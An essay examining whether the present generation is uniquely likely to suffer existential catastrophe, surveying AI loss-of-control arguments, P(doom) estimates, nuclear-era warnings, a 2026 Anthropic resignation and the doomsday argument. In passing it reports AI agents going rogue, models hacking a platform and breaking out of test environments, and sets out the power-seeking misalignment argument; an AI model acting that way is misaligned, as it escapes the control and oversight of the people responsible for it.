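# Is the present generation uniquely likely to be doomed? AI risk and the arguments against doomerism

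## What the claim of a doomed generation says

The doomed-generation claim is that people alive now face a far higher chance of existential catastrophe than people in earlier or later generations. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. People have made versions of this claim since the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945. Since 2023, most versions have been about artificial intelligence. The claim reached a mass audience in September 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly warned that AI might kill everyone within a decade.

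The claim that the present generation is uniquely likely to be doomed has two parts, that its risk is high and that its risk is higher than that of other generations. Either could be true without the other, and different evidence is relevant to each.

A war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left survivors able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe. The definition above is close to one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2013 and that the philosopher David Thorstad adopts in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Under the definition above, human extinction is an existential catastrophe whatever comes after it, but Bostrom wrote of the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might continue as machines after the last human died. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres uses "terminal extinction" for the permanent disappearance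 of the species and "final extinction" for a disappearance that also leaves no worthy successors.

### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe from AI

The news site Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), describes two fears about extremely powerful AI, that people could use it as a weapon or that they could lose control of it. A terrorist group might use an AI's expert help to make a biological weapon it could never have made alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a dictator or a rogue company could use AI to dominate the world. Permanent domination could count as an existential catastrophe even if most people survived.

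The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for policymakers, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to do it, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity. Because all three conditions are necessary, a sceptic needs to refute only one. Some experts argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

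Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing its goals into it line by line, and Amodei compares the process to growing something rather than building it. The resulting system may have goals that its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. According to the classic argument, power also helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on many hard tasks may learn to seek power in general and may end up taking it from people.

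Amodei thinks this argument is too simple. It assumes a machine that pursues one coherent goal by any means, whereas the models his company studies have absorbed a jumble of humanlike motives from human writing. He defends a weaker version. AI systems already behave in strange ways that nobody predicted. Some of that behaviour will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and a capable enough system that combined these traits could endanger everyone. This is a reason to worry, but it doesn't include a probability, and Amodei denies that it makes catastrophe inevitable or even probable.

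Nobody has yet observed a loss of control on that scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that the systems of the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities but fell well short of what such a scenario would require. AI has advanced since then, and by the autumn several companies had reported agents (AI systems that act on their own) going rogue, and OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Hong (2026) recounts in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*.

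### Doomers, doomerism and P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The shorthand seems to have started in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a rationality forum, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Axios lists estimates of 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Amodei and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make today's AI possible.

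These figures measure different things. Some people count only literal extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The estimates also cover different periods and assume different conditions. For example, a researcher might see a 50% chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century, a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone does, and no danger from AI otherwise. Her P(doom) is 20% if she assumes that superhuman AI arrives and 10% without that assumption. Either number could appear in a list beside the estimate of a colleague who considered only the next ten years.

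The term "doomer" is even looser. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* lists three views it can refer to: that extinction by AI is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, that it is highly probable but still worth fighting, and that it is inevitable and not worth fighting. Many AI researchers and heads of AI companies hold the first view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds the second. According to the site, few people are fatalistic about AI in the way some are about climate change.

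Rob Bensinger has proposed labels for people based on their P(doom). The labels refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. A person with a P(doom) under 2% is an "AGI risk fractionalist", one at 2–20% is "AGI-wary", one at 20–80% is "AGI-alarmed", and one above 80% is "AGI-grim". The labels have not caught on, but they are useful for seeing how much the so-called doomers differ. Hinton is AGI-wary, Amodei is somewhere between AGI-wary and AGI-alarmed, and Yampolskiy is AGI-grim.

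Doomerism is the belief, often held with resignation, that catastrophe is very likely or certain. The word is usually used by critics, who use it for different purposes. Amodei applies it to people who think doom is inevitable or who treat AI risk in a way he calls quasi-religious, and he wants to keep the subject respectable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who has put his own P(doom) at 70%, objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei is attacking anyone who speaks too plainly. President Trump uses the idea to dismiss AI risk altogether. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump called AI doomerism a hoax, along with the Russia investigation and climate change, and how his adviser David Sacks spoke of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Their targets include company heads who ask for regulation, so the White House places Amodei on the doomers' side even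 though he warns against doomerism.

Critics on the left, such as Lennard (2026) in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, also complain that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. This argument is about what deserves attention now, so it could be right even if the risk of extinction were high.

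Most people called "doomers" would choose another name. Many would rather describe themselves as AI safety advocates, according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, from the newsletter Obsolete. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the charge of pessimism in *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call themselves realists and ask readers to judge the arguments. A forum post, *Some reasons to not say doomer*, recommends "AI pessimist", though it acknowledges that the group may yet adopt "doomer" and use it until it no longer works as an insult.

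### Four claims in one

The doomed-generation claim contains three claims about risk, and most people who make it add one about action:

- The risk to people now alive is high.
- It is higher than earlier generations faced.
- It is higher than later generations will face.
- People now alive can change it.

Each can be true or false separately.

Whether the risk is high depends mainly on arguments about AI and on forecasts. A forecaster can take the inside view, which works from the details of the case, or the outside view, which works from the record of similar cases. The outside view needs a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable. For AI, the estimate depends almost entirely on which class the forecaster chooses. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *AI and Rumors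 of Impending Doom*, puts AI in a series of panics that all proved wrong, along with famine and overpopulation, which gives a base rate of zero. Someone who instead chose meetings between a more capable species and a less capable one would get a much higher rate. The doomsday argument, which is based on the number of people born so far, uses no facts about AI.

Those who think the present era is unique usually date the danger from nuclear weapons, as Andreas Mogensen does when he sets out their view in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*. The comparison then depends on which earlier generation is meant, because people now alive may be in more danger than people were in 1700 but less than people were in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. Lewis thinks that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever to have posed an existential threat and that dismantling arsenals has reduced it, which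 would make the Cold War generation the one in most danger. However, the war he describes, with hundreds of millions dead and whole economies in ruins, may not meet the definition of existential catastrophe. The historical record is also biased by an observation selection effect, because only survivors can examine it, and they would find a past without extinction whether the earlier risk had been small or large.

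A high risk now does not imply that later generations will be safer, as an example from Thorstad shows. The hazard rate is the chance that catastrophe occurs in a given period, if it has not occurred before. Suppose that it is 20% in every century. Thorstad picks this figure for concreteness, but it is close to published estimates, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six for an existential catastrophe by 2100. At that rate, humanity would complete four more centuries on average, since (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4, and its chance of lasting five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The next century, if humanity reached it, would be exactly as dangerous as the present one.

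If the risk is 20% in every century, the present century is still the most likely one for the end, as seen from today. The chance is 20% for this century, 16% for the next (0.8 × 0.2) and 12.8% for the one after. These numbers fall only because humanity may not survive to reach the later centuries, and anyone who does live in them faces the full 20%. A claim that one generation is uniquely doomed therefore has to be about the hazard rate, and it requires that rate to fall later on. This pattern is usually called the time of perils, a limited period of high risk after which the hazard rate falls to a low level and stays there. Nobody can check this against the future, so the evidence consists of models and of arguments about whether people will learn to manage the technologies that threaten them.

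A generation can also face a uniquely high risk of doom without being likely to be doomed. If the risk were one in a thousand this century and one in a million in every other century, the present would be uniquely dangerous but still fairly safe.

A century is also longer than most lives. At a constant risk of 20% per century, a person with 60 years left would face a risk of about 12.5% in that time, and a 25-year generation about 5%. Estimates of AI risk are hard to convert this way because many of the people who give them expect the danger to jump when AGI arrives.

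Whether people now alive can change the risk is a separate question, since an asteroid too big to deflect would doom a generation that could do nothing about it. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), defines influence without mentioning danger. One time is more influential than another if an altruist who cares about the long run would rather give extra resources to someone working directly on the problem then. Money can instead be invested for later, and a dollar that grows at 5% a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's later paper on the question. Spending now makes sense only if present opportunities are better than later ones by enough to make up for the lost growth. MacAskill thinks it very unlikely that the present is so special, and Mogensen disputes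 his arguments.

Surveys of how people behave when they expect the world to end are relevant to this part of the claim, as are experiments on framing, which vary how a message presents a risk while keeping the facts the same. These experiments can show whether a warning moves people to act or to give up. Neither the surveys nor the experiments can show how likely the catastrophe is.

### What an argument against doomerism may deny

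Some opponents of doomerism say that the probability of doom is low. Hong reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. In July, Huang had called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". The July statement is stronger, because a person could accept the one about 2030 and still expect a catastrophe by 2100. Huang also suspects that the AI leaders who warn of doom have ulterior motives, while Hong observes that AI development at full speed helps Nvidia sell chips, but neither point establishes the probability. Huang can also hold a low estimate without neglecting safety, which he calls "paramount".

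Others say that nobody can know the odds. Axios states that there is no scientific way to work them out, and Hinton, after giving his own estimate of 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". This is as good an objection to Huang's confidence as it is to Yampolskiy's 99.99%, but it doesn't settle what to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control unusually ambiguous, and warns that managing it could still take substantial preparation.

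One can also object to the resignation without disputing the probability. Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and the charge that it is self-fulfilling does not depend on the charge that it is false. If the chance of catastrophe is 60% when people work to prevent it and 90% when they do not, those who give up because they think the outcome is settled help bring about the higher risk. The same reasoning applies to 5% and 10%, but it holds only if people now alive can change the risk. Yudkowsky is certain about what superhuman AI would do but still thinks prevention is worth attempting, so he too opposes doomerism in the sense of resignation.

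## Warnings that the present generation may be the last

How much weight a warning of extinction deserves depends on who gives it, what that person was in a position to know and how definite the prediction is. It also helps to ask what the person wanted done, because almost everyone who has issued such a warning since 1945 was trying to prevent extinction.

### Nuclear weapons

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented what became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. Russell had drafted it, and Albert Einstein had signed it a few days before his death in April. Nine other scientists signed it too. An American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 had spread radioactive dust much further than its planners expected, and the signatories feared that a war with many such bombs would kill everyone, most of them slowly. The manifesto gave no date or probability.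 It said that no expert would call the worst outcome certain but none could rule it out, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". It asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully.

Most of the signatories were physicists. They understood the bombs but had no special knowledge of whether a war would start. Their gloom was therefore good evidence about what a nuclear war might do, but much weaker evidence about the chance that people then alive would die in one.

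The philosopher Günther Anders went further in *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1962), arguing that the age that began at Hiroshima is the last, however long it continues, because people cannot unlearn how to destroy themselves. On this view, any generation after 1945 may be the last, and the present one is not special among them. Anders thought the task was to make this age continue forever.

Anders also said that he and those like him were apocalyptic only in order to be wrong. In his retelling of the Noah story, nobody listens to warnings of the flood, so Noah puts on mourning clothes and grieves in the street for the people who will die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the prophecy may turn out false. Warnings of this kind are hard to judge afterwards, because survival does not refute them.

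The journalist Jonathan Schell based *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) on other people's research, particularly on the possibility that nuclear explosions would destroy much of the ozone layer. He conceded that nobody could be certain that even a full-scale nuclear war would cause extinction. But he argued that people should treat the possibility, morally, as if it were a certainty, because humanity, unlike the loser of an ordinary gamble, would get no second chance. He concluded that the world had to give up nuclear weapons and, eventually, the system of sovereign states that relies on war.

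Schell's reasoning explains why people who are unsure about extinction can still make extreme demands. But almost any powerful technology could conceivably lead to extinction, so a rule against ever taking that gamble would forbid nearly all of them, including some that might reduce other risks. People need at least a rough probability to decide which gambles to refuse, and Schell did not offer one.

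In *Cosmos* (1980), the astronomer Carl Sagan supposed that many civilisations destroy themselves during their "technological adolescence", when they have acquired dangerous powers but not yet the wisdom to handle them. Even if only one in a hundred survived it, he calculated, the galaxy might now hold millions of civilisations. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he wrote that some "safely pass through the time of perils", and later writers took the phrase "time of perils" from him. The metaphor of adolescence implies that the danger ends, which is the part of the doomed-generation claim that Anders rejected. Sagan had no observations to support his account, since nobody has found another civilisation, living or dead.

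### From Rees to AI

In 2003 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the odds that present civilisation would survive to the end of the century at no better than fifty-fifty. He was worried about engineered viruses, laboratory accidents and small groups with access to powerful technology, as well as nuclear weapons. His estimate includes collapses from which civilisation could later recover, so it does not measure the risk of existential catastrophe. It was also an informed person's overall judgement about biology and politics, fields far from his own.

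Rees later told a TED audience that he had called the book *Our Final Century?*, that his British publisher removed the question mark, and that the American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. American readers therefore saw a more certain warning with a much shorter deadline, although the estimate in the book was the same.

By 2023 AI had become the main subject of such warnings. In May of that year, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Like the signatories of 1955, they gave no probability, but many of them were building the technology they warned about, which most of the 1955 signatories had not done.

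In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares give the most absolute of these warnings. They claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, with anything like present techniques and understanding. They decline to say when, because they think it is often easier to predict where a process ends than how long it takes. They want an international treaty to stop the research, and suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

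*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim. A reader could accept its whole argument and still think that the present generation will probably be fine, because governments will stop the development of superhuman AI in time. The book also relies less on testimony than the other AI warnings do. Neither author builds leading AI models, and readers can examine their reasoning without first deciding how far to trust them.

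Amodei's essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, takes its title from Sagan and opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. The essay covers misaligned AI, the use of AI by terrorists and dictators, economic disruption, and the unforeseen effects of very rapid progress. Amodei thought AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields might be only one or two years away, though it could take much longer. He wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively. He called for laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices and for limits on selling advanced chips to China.

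Amodei knows more about unreleased AI models than almost anyone outside the leading companies. He also runs a business that depends on building them, and he argues that stopping is unrealistic. Readers may reasonably trust his account of the technology more than his judgement that his own company should continue. His warning is consistent with his rejection of doomerism, because he thinks humanity can get through the dangerous period.

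In the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, co-director Daniel Roher, who was expecting his first child, asks researchers and company heads whether this is a good time to have one. The technology critic Tristan Harris tells him about people working on AI risk who do not expect their children to reach high school. Harris is relaying the views of people he does not name, so his account does not show how common the belief is. Later that year, people inside the AI companies gave a warning under their own names.

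### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

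In the most quoted post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, also quotes his forecast that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

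Coxon complained that safety work could not withstand the pressure on it, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not accuse anyone of faking that work. Researchers see the danger and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and Coxon thought private companies should not make that decision alone. He said he was leaving the industry. In a post quoted by NDTV, he wrote that preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

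Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In a further post he called the risk from present models low. NDTV reported that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems building better AI systems, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. Coxon described similar fears to CNN the next day.

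Hubinger's figure is high even compared with other figures in this debate. Thorstad's illustrative risk of 20% per century comes to about 2.2% per decade, so Hubinger's minimum is more than four times as large. Hubinger also gave a probability for the period to 2036, whereas Coxon said only that people believe AI *could* kill everyone by about 2030.

Much of the coverage conflated these statements. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by reporting that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which attributed Coxon's date to all three. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the ten-year period and made the 10% sound like the chance that AI would be *able* to kill everyone. Fortune put "3 years of working at the lab" in its headline, although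 Coxon had spent most of that time at OpenAI.

More insiders joined in over the next two days. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (Fortune, 2026). His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Others appear in Zeteo's collection. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers shared it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He said he did not know his own probability of literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace.

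#### Reach and reaction

The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had come second to products, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that the world was in peril. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same danger.

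The message was therefore not new. Paddo thinks the thread spread because senior colleagues confirmed it, which had not happened before. Lichtenberg gives more weight to the public being readier to listen. Both could be right, and we cannot tell from the view counts which mattered more. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

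Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo observes, he agreed about the danger but not the remedy. In an essay published on 12 September, he had written that pacing AI development did not mean halting training or technical progress.

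Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, criticized the thread as one more doomsday post that left the public anxious and unsure what to do, and complained that Coxon had offered no answer. Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban, but only governments could impose one, and he suggested nothing that ordinary readers could do themselves.

#### What the insiders' word is worth

The episode is good evidence for Coxon's main factual claim, about what people in the companies believe. Named employees confirmed it in public while their employer was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts this claim but rejects the prediction itself. He writes that Coxon could report common thinking at the two companies after three years there, but that some of what Coxon said was speculation and some was outside Coxon's expertise.

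However, nobody knows how common this belief is. The people who replied to Coxon chose to do so, and employees who thought he was talking nonsense had less reason to post. Zeteo selected its nine people because they were warning of the danger. The July letter has many more signatures, but a person could sign a request for tools to pace AI without expecting anyone to die.

Many people suspect that such warnings are advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction can also promote the product as extraordinarily powerful. Coxon had anticipated the charge and denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026), so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he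 would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Critics also noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. Paddo takes this for an ordinary press embargo. An announcement can be both planned and sincere, and a company can profit from its staff's real fears.

Hubinger's sincerity does not make his estimate accurate. Stanciuc and paddo both note that his 10% is a personal estimate, and his post gives no calculation or record of similar cases to support it. His colleagues' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they did not form their views independently. They read the same research and talk to each other. Anthropic has also presented itself as the safety-minded company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021, so it probably attracts people who feared AI before they joined.

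Insiders have some knowledge that outsiders lack. When Hubinger says that AI is speeding up AI research faster than Anthropic expected, he is reporting something he can observe at work. Forecasting extinction also requires judging whether the resulting systems will be misaligned, whether they could defeat all human resistance and whether governments will step in first. Similarly, the physicists of 1955 knew the weapon well, but the probability of doom also depended on what people would do with it.

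### What the warnings have in common

Several appeals recur in these texts, whatever the danger. The oldest is that the present generation is the first to hold the means of its own destruction. Winston Churchill wrote in 1924 that mankind had, for the first time, "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination". He was thinking of future weapons as well as existing ones, but no one then had a weapon that could have done it, and his claim became plausible only with the hydrogen bomb, about thirty years later.

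Anders used "the last generation" to mean that nobody might come afterwards. Others have used it to mean the last people able to act in time. Barack Obama told the United Nations in 2014 that his was the first generation to feel the effects of climate change and the last that could do something about it. The German climate activists who called themselves Letzte Generation, or Last Generation, used the phrase in the same sense. A warning that time to act is running out can be true even if the problem kills none of the people now alive, so it does not support the claim that they are likely to be doomed.

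Warnings about both the bomb and AI mention children. The signatories of the 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto complained that people hardly imagined the danger to "themselves and their children and their grandchildren" and thought only of a vague humanity. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky quoted an email his partner sent after her daughter lost a tooth in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-4. He described the grief of thinking that the girl might not grow up. Roher built a film around the same thought. Mentioning children makes the loss easier to imagine and gives adults a reason to care about a date they may not live to see.

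AI warnings are more likely than nuclear ones to come with a date. Nuclear weapons already existed in 1955, and a war could have started on any day, so the signatories did not need to forecast when the danger would arrive. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so anyone who warns about it has to say something about when it will, or explain, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, why they won't. A date within the listener's own life makes the warning more urgent, but often doesn't make it testable. Coxon's statement that AI *could* kill everyone by 2031 will not be refuted if everyone is still alive then, and Hubinger's estimate, if it is close to 10%, leaves about a 90% chance that humanity is still here in 2036.

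None of these appeals counts against a warning. Someone who had discovered a real danger would also mention the children and the time left.

### Moods and panics

In the same essay, Torres places the warnings in a longer history of "existential moods". An existential mood is a general feeling about humanity's prospects, based on what people take for granted about whether extinction is possible, how likely it is, whether it could come soon, and what could cause it. According to Torres, nearly everyone thought humanity was indestructible for most of Western history. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes believed that all humans would one day disappear but would return as the cosmic cycle went on. Christians expected the world as they knew it to end and humanity to live on with God.

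That confidence weakened in the nineteenth century. Byron imagined an Earth without people in his poem *Darkness* (1816), and Mary Shelley published *The Last Man* in 1826. In the early 1850s physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics and saw that it implied the Earth would inevitably become too cold to live on, though only in the immensely distant future. Torres quotes Russell, who wrote in 1903 that all human achievement is "destined to extinction in the vast death of the solar system".

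Russell also presented the manifesto of 1955, when the end was uncertain and possibly close. Torres's book *Human Extinction* dates a new mood, the fear that humanity would destroy itself, to the nuclear age. Another mood followed in the 1980s and early 1990s, after scientists had found evidence that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs and people realised that nature could also kill them suddenly. In the most recent mood, people expect that the worst dangers are still to come, many from technologies that nobody has built yet.

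Several of these changes in mood followed discoveries, so this history isn't enough reason to dismiss the latest one as a fashion. People became more afraid after 1945 because the atomic bomb was a real danger, and they had been wrong to feel safe from asteroids before that risk was discovered. People may now be more afraid than the evidence justifies, but they can also underestimate a danger for centuries.

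Tyler Austin Harper, a literary scholar, sees fears of human extinction as cyclical. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, published in the New York Times in January 2024, he compared present fears about AI, climate change and pandemics with those of the 1920s. The First World War and the influenza of 1918 had just killed tens of millions of people. H. G. Wells described history as a race between education and catastrophe, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers exterminate humanity. Harper argues that such panics express the anxieties of elites in times of social change.

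Harper calls it a panic when people are convinced that humanity is flawed beyond repair and bound to destroy itself, and he thinks this cynicism makes disaster more likely. He does not claim that the dangers are imaginary. Those who feared in the 1920s that another world war would be worse than the first were right, though humanity survived it. Harper's diagnosis fits people who have given up hope much better than it fits Coxon, who quit his job to ask for a change of course. Explaining why people are afraid also does not settle how large the danger is, because elites who worry about losing their position may still have noticed a real threat.

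## The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument starts from the number of people born so far, roughly 100 billion, rather than from expert testimony or facts about weapons or AI. If humanity settles the galaxy and eventually numbers in the hundreds of trillions, we are among the very first people to live, whereas if it dies out within a few centuries, our place in the order of births is unremarkable. Those who accept the argument conclude that early extinction is more likely than evidence about wars, asteroids and machines alone would suggest.

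The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it, according to *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. Most people who hear the argument suspect a mistake, but Bostrom remarks in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* that their objections tend to be incompatible with each other.

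### A birth rank as evidence

The argument depends on the self-sampling assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the humans who will ever live. Bostrom's primer supports it with the example of a hundred cubicles, each with one person inside. Ninety are blue on the outside and ten are red, and nobody inside can see which colour theirs is. If everyone bets that their own cubicle is blue, 90 people win, compared with about 50 if everyone decides by tossing a coin.

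Bostrom also compares a person's birth rank to a numbered ball. Suppose one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to a million. You draw number 7 without knowing which urn it came from. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so if the urns were equally likely beforehand, you can be 99.999% sure that you drew from the small one.

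For humanity, suppose there are only two possibilities, a total of 200 billion people or a total of 200 trillion. From ordinary evidence you give the smaller total a probability of 1%. You then consider that your own rank is about 100 billion. Under the self-sampling assumption, the chance of having exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. Bayes's rule gives

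P(small total | your rank) = (0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.91.

The probability of early extinction has risen from 1% to 91%. A person's exact birth rank makes no difference as long as it is below 200 billion. Bostrom used a rank of 60 billion and a prior of 5%, which rises to about 98%. But a prior of one in a million rises only to about 0.1%, so someone with very strong grounds for expecting a long future could accept the argument and still think early extinction unlikely.

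The result is therefore a shift in probability, not a forecast, as Leslie emphasised. He wanted it to make people more careful. In the example, if precautions cut the prior from 1% to 0.1%, the final figure would fall from 91% to about 50%, so the argument gives no reason to stop trying to reduce the risk. The argument also raises the probability of every cause of doom by the same factor, provided each would lead to the same small total number of humans. Someone who thought that AI accounted for half the risk beforehand should still think so afterwards.

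An obvious objection is that we were not drawn at random from a pool of all humans, past, present and future. In *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a 1999 review of Leslie's book for the London Review of Books, Mark Greenberg called the argument a "probabilistic illusion". He pointed out that we are necessarily alive when we consider our place in history, and concluded that people who are not alive now do not belong in the pool. Bostrom replies that the self-sampling assumption is a rule for assigning probabilities under uncertainty and doesn't require that anything placed us in history at random. A person can be wrong about what year it is, so it makes sense to ask how likely each possible year is.

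That reply shows that the assumption is coherent, but not that anyone has to adopt it. The people in the cubicles don't know their colour, whereas we have always known roughly when we live. Bostrom looked for a realistic situation in which someone would have all our evidence about the future except their own birth rank, and would then have to reason as the argument requires. He didn't find one, and he conceded that a sceptic could still reasonably cite the difference between the two cases as an objection.

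### Gott's rule and the number of years left

Gott's version needs no prior probabilities. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of that life. At the early edge of this range, 2.5% of the life has passed and 97.5% remains, which is 39 times as much. At the late edge, the proportions are reversed. So, with 95% confidence, the thing will last another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. The 50% interval runs from a third of its present age to three times that age. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The 50% interval would have put its remaining life at between 2.7 and 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

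Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, reports Gott's result for humanity. Taking the species to be 200,000 years old, Gott found a 95% chance that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. But population has grown enormously, so a randomly chosen human is much more likely than a randomly chosen year to fall late in human history. The self-sampling assumption therefore requires counting births instead of years. With 100 billion births so far, the 95% interval runs from 2.6 billion to 3.9 trillion births to come. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that is between 20 and 30,000 years, so the change of unit alone reduces the lower limit from about 5,000 years to 20.

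The number of years left under the argument also depends on future birth rates. Another 100 billion births, which would bring the total to the 200 billion of the example, would take about 770 years at the present rate and about 7,700 years at a tenth of it. A shrinking population could therefore make the doomsday argument compatible with a very long future. But the decline could also end in extinction. If births kept falling by 1% a year, only about 13 billion more people would ever be born. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) cites Henry Gee, who expects extinction within 10,000 years, partly because of contraception and the cost of raising children. Extinction through falling births would confirm the argument's prediction of a small total without dooming anyone now alive.

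At the present rate, about 7.8 billion people will be born in the next 60 years. Gott's rule puts the chance that humanity ends within that time at 7.8/107.8, or about 7%. The chance for the following 60 years is slightly lower, if humanity survives the first 60 and births stay level. The risk is substantial, but it isn't much higher for people now alive than for their grandchildren.

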